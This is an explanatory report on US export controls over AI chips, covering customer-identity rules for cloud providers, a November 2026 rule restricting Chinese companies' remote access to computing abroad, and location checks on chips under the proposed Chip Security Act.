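
The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule since. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the training reports and much of the reseller scheme. Trump's own 2021 order remains in force, so BIS could still finalize the basic identity-check requirements.

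### A narrower scheme modelled on banking

Egan and Heim published their proposal three months before BIS did. They wanted closer checks on far fewer customers.

| | BIS, 2024 | Egan and Heim, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers to check | All foreign customers, however small | Anyone, American or foreign, who rents enough computing to train a leading model |
| Identity | Basic contact, payment and internet details | Also incorporation papers, directors, and the owners' birth dates, home addresses and ID numbers |
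| Intended use | Reports only on the training of large models | A stated purpose, which the provider compares with actual use |
| Reports to the government | Large training runs by foreign customers | Customers who fit a high-risk profile |

A customer might fit the high-risk profile because it is on the Entity List, has strong ties to a country of concern, cannot explain where its money comes from, or wants much more computing power than the leading models have needed.

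The scheme would begin at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Egan and Heim estimate that this much computing costs about $50 million. Providers bill by the hour, so they already record how long each customer uses each type of chip and can calculate the total without seeing the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

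V3 would probably have fallen below this threshold too, since its notional rent was $5.6 million. Egan and Heim expected such problems and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, partly because better training methods let developers achieve the same results with less computing power.

One proposal would keep American clouds open to Chinese customers, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time. It would require a licence only for companies on the Entity List that want computing above a set threshold.

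### How far the comparison with banks holds

A reporting rule can exist for years without much effect, as happened in banking. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers avoided these reports by splitting their money into smaller deposits, a practice called "structuring" that is now a crime.

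An AI developer could similarly split its work among several cloud companies to stay below the threshold at each. Splitting a $90,000 deposit into ten of $9,000 doesn't reduce its value, but ten separate clusters are much less useful for training than one large one. Orders for thousands of chips also usually go through a provider's sales staff. Splitting works better for small experiments or for running a finished model.

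To detect a customer splitting its computing work among several providers, cloud companies would have to compare customer lists, which might break competition law. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. They also want the government to explain what sharing the law allows.

The comparison with banks is much weaker for chip resellers. Banks need one another to complete payments, and a transfer normally leaves a record at both the sending and the receiving bank. Both banks are legally required to check their customers, and other banks may stop handling payments for a bank that doesn't. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, promotes common standards and publishes a list of countries that fall short.

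A reseller can sell a server to another company without involving Nvidia or any shared system. The next buyer may be in a country that does not enforce US export law, and the server will work just as well there. One careless or dishonest reseller can defeat careful checks by everyone before it in the chain. Cloud companies are closer to banks, because they have a continuing relationship with the customer and can close its account.

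Even banks have not solved the problem of shell companies, although American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim hoped a new federal requirement that companies disclose their beneficial owners would help. It took effect in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A Chinese buyer could therefore use an American shell company that doesn't have to tell the Treasury who owns it.

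### Checks in exchange for chips

BIS can also make customer checks a condition of getting chips. This reaches foreign data centres that the 2024 cloud proposal would have missed.

In October 2024 BIS opened its "validated end user" programme to data centres. The programme lets trusted foreign buyers receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their ownership, security, and current and prospective customers, and to accept inspections by US officials. Approved centres would also have to report regularly. Data centres in China and the other arms-embargoed countries could not apply.

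This arrangement suits a business that buys chips repeatedly, because such a business would lose a valuable privilege by breaking the rules. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule replaced the programme with two new versions, one mainly for companies from the United States and its closest allies and one for others. BIS has since rescinded the Diffusion Rule, and it is unclear in what form the programme survives. Microsoft's shipments to the United Arab Emirates went ahead under licences instead.

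The January 2026 conditions on selling H200s to China require more of the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to obtain the buyer's KYC procedures and submit them with the licence application. The exporter also has to list remote users from China and several other countries. For a cloud company such as Alibaba or Tencent, that could mean listing most of the customers who will use the chips, and the list would soon be out of date.

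The conditions also cover what customers make with the chips. A buyer that provides cloud services may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. It also may not give military users or companies on the Entity List remote access to anything trained on the chips. Read literally, the first restriction would prevent Alibaba from releasing such a model for anyone to download, as it has often done with its Qwen models.

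BIS says it will routinely check exporters' certifications, which is easiest for facts such as a chip's speed. Once the chips are in China, BIS needs the cooperation of Chinese authorities to inspect a data centre. It would learn about an undisclosed customer mainly from the company that broke the rule. The conditions remain in force but apply to few new sales, because Nvidia halted shipments of these chips to China in November.

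### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would bring remote access under export controls. The House passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. The House passed another version in January 2026. That bill was still pending in the Senate in mid-November, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

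The bill does not set out a customer check, but if remote access required a licence for some users, a provider would have to identify its users to know when it needed one. BIS wrote the November 2026 rule under its existing powers over chips. The bill would give it clearer authority over the rental of remote access to chips.

### Privacy, cost and foreign clouds

BIS received 21 comments in 2021 when it first asked for views on identity checks for cloud customers, and its 2024 proposal responds to them. Some commenters doubted that checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to avoid identity verification. Others worried about privacy, cost and losing customers to foreign competitors, all of which Egan and Heim discuss.

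Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' data, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. Egan and Heim reply that a provider can already learn a great deal from chip-hours, chip types and how the chips are connected. This is a good answer if the aim is to measure how much computing a customer uses, but it is less convincing if the provider has to establish what the computing is for, because training a model and running one for many users can both need a large number of chips. Some commenters also worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law over personal information. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that those laws either do not protect the information it wanted or allow exceptions.

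BIS estimated that its proposal would cost between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be of much use. The higher figure assumes that the rule would affect 1,837 companies, most of them telecoms resellers that probably do not sell cloud services. But it also assumes that each company would open only 1,000 new foreign accounts a year, at about $39 per check. A large provider could open far more, and a million checks would cost it $39 million.

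The burden would also fall on companies with little money for compliance. According to i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), most of the trade group's members, which include cloud and web-hosting companies, are small or medium-sized. The proposal would have let a reseller adopt its supplier's programme, but it did not exempt small companies, because BIS thought hackers could use them too. Egan and Heim's threshold would largely spare small companies, because few of them can rent out enough chips to train a leading model.

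Commenters also warned that foreign customers might leave American providers for foreign ones. Egan and Heim accept that this could happen if the United States acted alone, and recommend that it agree on common rules with countries that have many data centres. As a last resort, the United States could withhold chips from countries or companies that refused to take part.

Chinese developers can already rent large clusters outside American clouds, as they have from Indosat and Datasection. These rentals are not evidence that KYC rules drove those customers away, because the 2024 proposal never took effect. But a rule covering only American cloud companies would probably miss some of the customers that matter most to export controls. A condition attached to the chips would also apply to Indosat and Datasection, but it would still depend on them to report their customers honestly.

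## The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026 BIS began to control the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its interim final rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 758 H100s. The rule also requires a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved, unless the recipient is American or has an American parent company.

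Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. A company in Shanghai can still rent ordinary server processors or a small number of AI chips in Osaka without anyone needing a licence for remote access.

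### What needs a licence

The main provision is section 744.24, a new section of the Export Administration Regulations. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers AI chips under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers these items needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to or for a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in Group D:5. BIS reviews applications case by case.

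The data centre can be in any foreign country, including close American allies such as Japan and Norway. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas has not been exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States seems to fall outside the new control. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers".

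The rule covers running a finished model as well as training one. The only kind of use it excludes is recommending products or content, so a Chinese carmaker that rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand to develop driving software is in the same position as a Chinese developer of language models.

Foreign server makers cannot avoid the rule by adding their own parts. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product is normally not subject to US export controls if controlled American components make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that this exception does not apply to section 744.24. A Japanese server with eight Nvidia chips is therefore covered no matter how many of its other parts are Japanese.

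### The threshold in chips

Computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,830, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips that reach the threshold | Eight-chip servers needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 | about 15,830 | about 758 | 95 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 | 42 |

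A data centre could thus supply a Chinese company with up to 94 full H100 servers, or four of Nvidia's newer 72-chip Blackwell racks, before this provision required a licence. *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に* (2026), from the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞), points out that 12,000,000 TPP is exactly 2,500 chips of 4,800 TPP each, and 4,800 is one of the limits BIS uses to decide whether a chip is advanced.

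BIS's descriptions of the rule leave unclear whether an operator has to add up the chips of all its Chinese customers. One refers to computing power for "an entity" and another to computing power for "companies". Ten tenants with 100 H100s each would be far below the threshold separately but well above it together. A cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers' chips together.

### Comparison with training runs

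DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. That cluster had about 32.4 million TPP, 2.7 times the threshold. Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek used 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for V4-Pro, its largest model of 2026. Those chips would have had 72 million to 90 million TPP, or 6 to 7.5 times the threshold.

But the threshold limits how fast a tenant can compute, not for how long. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours. On 757 H800s, just under the threshold, it would take about 153 days instead of 57, if the smaller cluster ran as efficiently. A Chinese developer could therefore repeat the training abroad in about five months without exceeding the threshold.

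Larger models would take too long to train at this scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, which would take 757 chips more than four and a half years. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, would take over twelve years at V3's efficiency. The limit therefore prevents the largest training runs, but not runs on the scale that made DeepSeek famous. Better training methods will let developers do more with the same computing power, so BIS may have to lower the limit if it wants the same effect in a few years.

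Every large rental reported in the press is far above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Jakarta are about seven times the threshold, Tencent's 15,000 in Japan and Australia at least 45 times, and the 36,000 that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia 108 times. Whether to license the largest rentals would be a major decision for BIS, and "case-by-case review" gives little indication of what it would decide.

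### Linked data centres

The threshold also applies to the total across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay below it by dividing a customer's chips among buildings that work together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and digital links are enough. If an operator runs 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Singapore as one service, a Chinese customer with access to all of them has access to 800 under the rule.

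Most large cloud companies connect their sites in some way, so the rule's effect on them depends largely on how closely sites must work together before BIS treats them as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also considers the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues to raise with BIS.

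### New customers and existing contracts

The control continues to apply to chips after their first sale. Suppose an operator in Osaka buys 1,000 H100s for a Japanese games company to use. The operator needs no licence under section 744.24. Two years later the games company leaves, and a developer from Shanghai wants to use all 1,000 chips. The operator now needs a licence, although the chips have not moved. It would need one even if it had bought the servers second-hand and had never dealt with the original exporter.

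An existing customer can also pass the threshold by renting more chips. An operator needs no licence under this provision to serve a Chinese tenant with 500 H100s, but if the tenant asks for another 300, the operator has to get one or refuse the request.

Data centres that supplied more than the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, so operators who have done everything asked of them could still miss the deadline if BIS does not decide on their applications quickly. A 30-day grace period also covers some shipments that were already on their way.

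An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a young cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips to keep its customers, but less so for an operator that already has all the chips it wants and could collect rent until the contract ends. BIS could put such an operator on the Entity List, which might also cut it off from spare parts and software updates.

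### The exclusion for recommender systems

Online shops and social networks use large numbers of AI chips to decide which products or videos to show each person. BIS excludes these "commercial recommender systems" from section 744.24 because it thinks they do not pose the same threat to national security.

According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the exclusion covers AI that companies design and use only to rank, filter or recommend products and content based on people's behaviour or purchases. It does not cover AI that generates text, images, audio, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations. For example, an assistant that talks to shoppers and suggests shoes would not qualify. Companies must also report their use of the exclusion.

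The distinction is easier to write into a contract than to check. A cloud company can see that its customer's chips are busy but may not be able to tell what they are doing. The customer can also switch a server from ranking videos to training a language model without moving any hardware.

### Licences for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced AI chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies to any number of chips, whether or not the buyer's customers are Chinese. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

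Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS did not publish its evidence for each of the five countries. The case for Singapore and Malaysia is fairly clear from the Megaspeed investigation, and BIS also listed companies in Thailand connected to Megaspeed. Indonesia was the site of INF Tech's rental, which was generally considered lawful at the time. The reason for including Brazil is less obvious.

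Chips for companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement. In return, the exporter must file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Each report has to include:

- the names, addresses and telephone numbers of all parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
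- the final destination
- the product's name, classification number and TPP

This gives American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia. An American company that builds a data centre in Johor can bring in chips without waiting for a licence from BIS, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for each shipment. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so the American company still needs a licence to rent computing power above the threshold to a Chinese customer.

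Section 744.24 relies on the seller or operator knowing about a Chinese user, while the five-country requirement applies even when nobody knows of one. The five-country requirement therefore lets BIS examine a new company like Megaspeed before the chips leave, instead of investigating it two years later. But a smuggling network could move to a sixth country, and BIS would have to notice the move before the government could add that country to the requirement.

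### Chip factories and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule also affects chips designed by companies other than Nvidia and its competitors. Since January 2025, US export rules have presumed that a chip from an unapproved designer is controlled. Foundries now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country for which AI chips need a licence. The aim is to stop companies from these countries from having advanced chips made elsewhere. The five newly added countries include Singapore, so a legitimate chip designer there may now find it harder to have its chips made in Taiwan.

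BIS used the same document to delete most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the deletions include the worldwide country tiers, the controls on model weights and the certification scheme for data centres. BIS decided it could control transfers of weights more effectively through licence requirements based on their destination and use.

### What sellers and data centres have to find out

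The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in Group D:5 or Macau. To comply, a data centre or its supplier would have to establish:

- where the customer's real headquarters is, and where its ultimate parent's is
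- whether anyone in those countries owns part of the customer, either directly or through other companies
- whether anyone there controls it in another way, for example by choosing its directors
- who will use the chips if the customer plans to rent them to others
- whether the customer will use them on behalf of a Chinese company
- how much computing power all such users will have, including at linked sites

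The word "any" makes this search much wider than the licence requirement. A two percent Chinese stake in a tenant would not make the tenant Chinese, but the operator is still supposed to look for it. Nobody could trace every owner of a company with thousands of shareholders, so operators will have to guess how much checking BIS considers robust. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the purpose of the search is to stop companies from evading the rule by reorganising or spinning off a subsidiary. Owners may do this in stages that each look innocent, as with Megaspeed's two changes of ownership in 2023.

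BIS's cost estimate seems low for this amount of work. It expects about 970 more filings a year, taking 440 hours and costing $16,720 in total. That is about 27 minutes per filing, hardly enough time to read the share register of a company with one foreign owner, let alone identify that owner's shareholders.

### A tenant spread over unlinked sites

Suppose a developer from Shanghai rents 300 B200s from each of four unrelated cloud companies in Japan. Each company supplies about 10.8 million TPP, just below the threshold, but the developer has 43.2 million in total. If the sites do not share work or data, none of the four companies needs a licence under section 744.24, and each may be unaware of the developer's other rentals.

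Four separate clusters would be little use for training one large model, though they could run finished models. If the developer used its own software to combine the clusters for one training run, BIS could argue that this linked them.

The developer could have another problem if it rents from a small data centre. In the document introducing the rule, BIS says its older controls already apply when a Chinese company is the main remote user and takes more than 50 percent of a data centre's computing power. That claim is open to dispute, but if BIS is right, a cloud company with 400 B200s could not safely rent 300 of them to the Shanghai developer, even though 300 is below the new threshold. In early November, Nvidia demanded that overseas cloud companies do at least 51 percent of their business outside China, which would help them stay below the 50 percent limit.

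Splitting is also impractical for China's demand as a whole, though one developer could use it for a while. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that China could have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents (range 680,000 to 1.46 million) by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Spreading a million across sites that each stay below the threshold would take more than 1,300 sites.

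### A tenant with a 40 percent Chinese owner

The headquarters test does not use an ownership percentage. If a Singapore company's founders run it from Singapore and own 60 percent of it, a Beijing investor who owns the other 40 percent is not its parent, and the company can rent any number of chips without a licence under section 744.24.

The answer could change if hundreds of small investors held the 60 percent and the Beijing investor chose most of the directors. BIS could then argue that the investor controlled the company and was in effect its parent. Its case would be even stronger if the managers approved purchases and received instructions in Beijing, because the company's own headquarters would arguably be there.

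The data centre operator has to look into the 40 percent stake in either case, and should also ask when it became 40 percent. A Chinese parent that sold a fifth of the company to a friend a month before the rental has probably done what BIS is trying to prevent. And if the Singapore company trains a model for its Beijing investor, the computing power is "for" a Chinese company, wherever the tenant is headquartered.

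### A reseller between the landlord and the user

The requirement applies even when a user gets access through an intermediary, because section 744.24 covers indirect access. Using an intermediary may still prevent the company renting out the computing power from learning who the user is.

Speedmatrix, which BIS put on the Entity List with Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). BIS requires "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" to get the licence when a new use begins. In such an arrangement, the company operating the chips would be the obvious applicant because it knows its customer. A landlord that supplies only the building and electricity may know little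 about what happens on the servers. It would be at greater risk if it knew that a Chinese company was behind its tenant and continued to help.

According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, computing power also counts as "for" a Chinese company that never logs in, if the supplier knows that a customer from elsewhere is training a model for that company, taking part in such training or providing it with a model. Without this provision, a Shenzhen company could avoid the rule by paying a Singapore consultancy to train a model and send it the weights. But the provision could also affect a European developer that rents a cluster in Norway and has a few Chinese companies among its customers. BIS should clarify how much of that developer's computing would count towards the threshold, because the same servers may process requests from Chinese and European customers in the same minute.

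### A social media company that trains language models

ByteDance is the obvious case, since it runs TikTok and develops large language models. According to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026), it had access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway in 2025 through its Singapore subsidiary, Spring. Spring rented them from Nscale, a British cloud company that also supplies Anthropic. Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue that year, but Nscale's filings for its planned American share sale did not name ByteDance.

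Spring's Singapore address makes no difference because its ultimate parent is in Beijing. The chips have at least 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. If ByteDance used all of them to rank TikTok videos, the exclusion for recommender systems would apply, provided the companies filed the required reports. If ByteDance used them all for language models, Nscale would need a licence.

Mixed use is harder because the exclusion covers only computing power used solely for recommendations. The safest arrangement would be separate servers for each purpose, with fewer than 334 B200s for language models. Even then, Nscale would depend largely on ByteDance to say which work ran on which servers. ByteDance could also use the exempt chips to recommend videos and move other chips it owns or rents to language models, so the exclusion does not require it to reduce its work on language models.

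Some recommendation systems now use the same kinds of neural network as language models, and a developer could add written explanations or a chat function to one. Under a strict reading, the exclusion would no longer cover that system as soon as it began to generate text.

### A Malaysian cloud that serves an American developer

A Malaysian-owned cloud company that buys 5,000 B200s for a customer in San Francisco needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. It has no Chinese user, so section 744.24 does not add a licence requirement.

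The American customer probably does not change this. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", meaning the final recipients or users of the goods. BIS has usually treated the company that holds the chips as their user and the cloud's customer as the buyer of a service. Treating the customer as the user here would be strange, although BIS's argument about Chinese tenants comes close to doing so. The cloud company could ask BIS before relying on that reading.

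The customer could avoid the problem by importing the chips itself and paying the Malaysian company only for the building and power. The Malaysian company would then lose the more valuable part of the business. A rule meant to stop diversion to China would move work from a local cloud company to an American one, without changing the chips or who uses them. Anthropic already leases its own equipment under a similar arrangement in its Anthropic Direct programme.

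### The unusual drafting of the rule

BIS normally writes its own rules, but it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, had written this one and that BIS had acted at their direction. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

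A few days before the announcement, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was finalising the rule and that the rule could help answer criticism of the department. The announcement came within days of Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with Alice Huang of Megaspeed.

Who wrote the rule matters partly because BIS has to interpret it and decide on the licences. Companies that find a gap will ask BIS what the words mean, and BIS's answer may depend on what officials elsewhere intended. It may also matter for trade policy, because the Treasury Secretary announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule as part of the truce with China, and his department is now involved in another rule that Beijing might want removed. Nothing in the remote access rule makes it temporary, but the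 Affiliates Rule was not temporary either when it took effect.

The government also skipped the usual step of asking for comments first. The 132-page rule took effect on the day of publication under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). That left Chinese companies no time to buy chips before the new requirements applied, but it also meant nobody outside the government had tested the definitions. Companies can send comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS can then change the rule. The 90-day deadline for existing services falls only four weeks later, so operators have to apply under definitions that may soon change.

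### The reaction in Malaysia

The new requirements are a particular problem for Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects that rely on demand from Chinese AI companies may be at risk.

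Investors reacted quickly to the rule. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data centre business, fell by as much as 19 percent during trading on 17 November. The fall reflects what investors feared before any company had applied for a licence.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the rule. He also wanted Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of data centres that provide services to third parties, such as resellers, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once the United States officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's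 *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) also reported a call for clearer guidance and more support for companies.

By 1 December the minister was concerned about enforcement. He told parliament that Malaysia lacked proper records of who had bought advanced chips, and he asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Singapore had already complained that the United States was slow to help with the Megaspeed investigation.

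BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. It would be hard to justify punishing Malaysia for failing to find chips if the United States had refused Malaysia's request to be told who bought them. American law generally keeps the contents of export licence applications confidential, but the Commerce Secretary can release them if that is in the national interest.

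### Can BIS enforce it?

Bureaucracy Times asks whether new licences will achieve more than better enforcement of the old ones would, and how the government will measure success. The Megaspeed case gives some reason for doubt, because about two years passed between the start of the investigation and the company's listing. BIS now has to decide on existing Chinese rentals by February, handle licences for five more countries and read monthly reports from exporters, while continuing its investigations.

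Licence applications and reports should make enforcement easier by giving BIS a record of lawful new shipments to the five countries, including the recipients' parent companies. If chips from one of those shipments turn up elsewhere, investigators will know whom to ask. The record will not cover chips that arrived earlier, such as most of the 136,000 that Megaspeed imported.

Remote use is harder to detect than a missing shipment. If a Malaysian cloud company secretly rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, an inspector would find the chips at the declared address, with matching serial numbers and normal electricity use. The evidence would be in contracts, payments and network records, which may belong to a reseller in another country.

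BIS may therefore get its best information from the companies themselves. Nvidia can refuse to supply a cloud company that will not identify its tenants, and large operators would lose more from a cut in supplies than they would earn from one hidden customer. This threat will work less well on small operators that buy second-hand servers and do not expect to need Nvidia again.

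## Checking where chips are after they are sold

Once an AI chip leaves the United States, BIS can usually find out where it is only by asking the owner or sending somebody to look. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in December 2026, would require regular checks on advanced chips sent abroad. Some of these checks could run over the internet, because a chip that responds to a signal very quickly cannot be far from where the signal was sent. Nvidia has built software that uses this principle and plans to require many foreign cloud companies to run it.

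### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members led by Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the bill in May 2025. The original House text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require advanced chips to have mechanisms "that implement location verification". By July a draft amendment, U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed several kinds of check:

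- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic certifications by an American company that it or its subsidiaries still control all the chips
- location checks by response time
- other mechanisms that the Secretary chooses

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the amended bill's deadlines with the original ones.

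| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Use of the stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require suitable ones | Commerce may require them, up to 2 years after the assessment |

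The March version still lets Commerce choose among the mechanisms, so it could rely on audits alone and never require chips to report their location. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Commerce could require surprise audits in its rules, but the bill would not force it to.

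In early December, congressional leaders added the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The negotiators released their text on 8 December, and the House Rules Committee was due to consider it the next day, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). If the March deadlines survive and the bill becomes law in December, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms.

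### What a response time shows

Checking a chip's location by response time requires a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The landmark sends the chip an unpredictable random number, signed so that the chip can tell who sent it. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark verifies the chip's signature and measures how long the exchange took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

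maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip takes time to sign its answer. A radio link is faster than fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious checker would allow for 1,500 km.

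Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Singapore, so a response from a chip there would take at least 19 milliseconds through fibre, or nearly 13 by radio. A response in 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and everywhere farther away. A response in 30 milliseconds would not prove that the chip was in China, because congestion could have slowed a response from Johor.

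Using several landmarks can give a better estimate, since the chip must be within range of all of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a think tank's case for the bill, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is accurate enough in most places to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centres in the same city holds it. If one Malaysian company sold its servers to another across town, the check would probably show no change, even though the sale could need a US licence.

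The landmarks would cost little. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives estimates of under $1 million to develop the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. At the price Indosat paid, $12.5 million would buy about 290 Blackwell chips.

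### Why the chip needs its own key

Without a key, a reply would show only that some computer was near the landmark. A smuggler could send the chips to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary laptop in Johor to reply for them. If each chip has a secret key that its owner cannot read, only that chip can sign the challenge correctly. The laptop could forward the challenge to Shenzhen and return the signed answer, but the extra distance would make the reply too late. The chip also cannot prepare its answers in advance, because each challenge is new.

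The check therefore depends on keeping the key secret. Somebody who extracted it could put a copy in the laptop and run the real chip anywhere. According to Avellar and Grunewald, recent Nvidia chips already have keys for proving their identity, and researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the location check on H100s. But Nvidia says its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, supports such signed proof only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, Voltgrid News reports. That would leave out the H100s and H200s that foreign data centres already have.

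A smuggler could also use a fast private line to make a distant chip seem closer than it is. This can work because most checks assume that data travels more slowly over the internet than light does through fibre, which makes their estimates more precise. A check that relies only on the speed of light avoids this mistake, but needs landmarks close to the chips. An attacker who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements.

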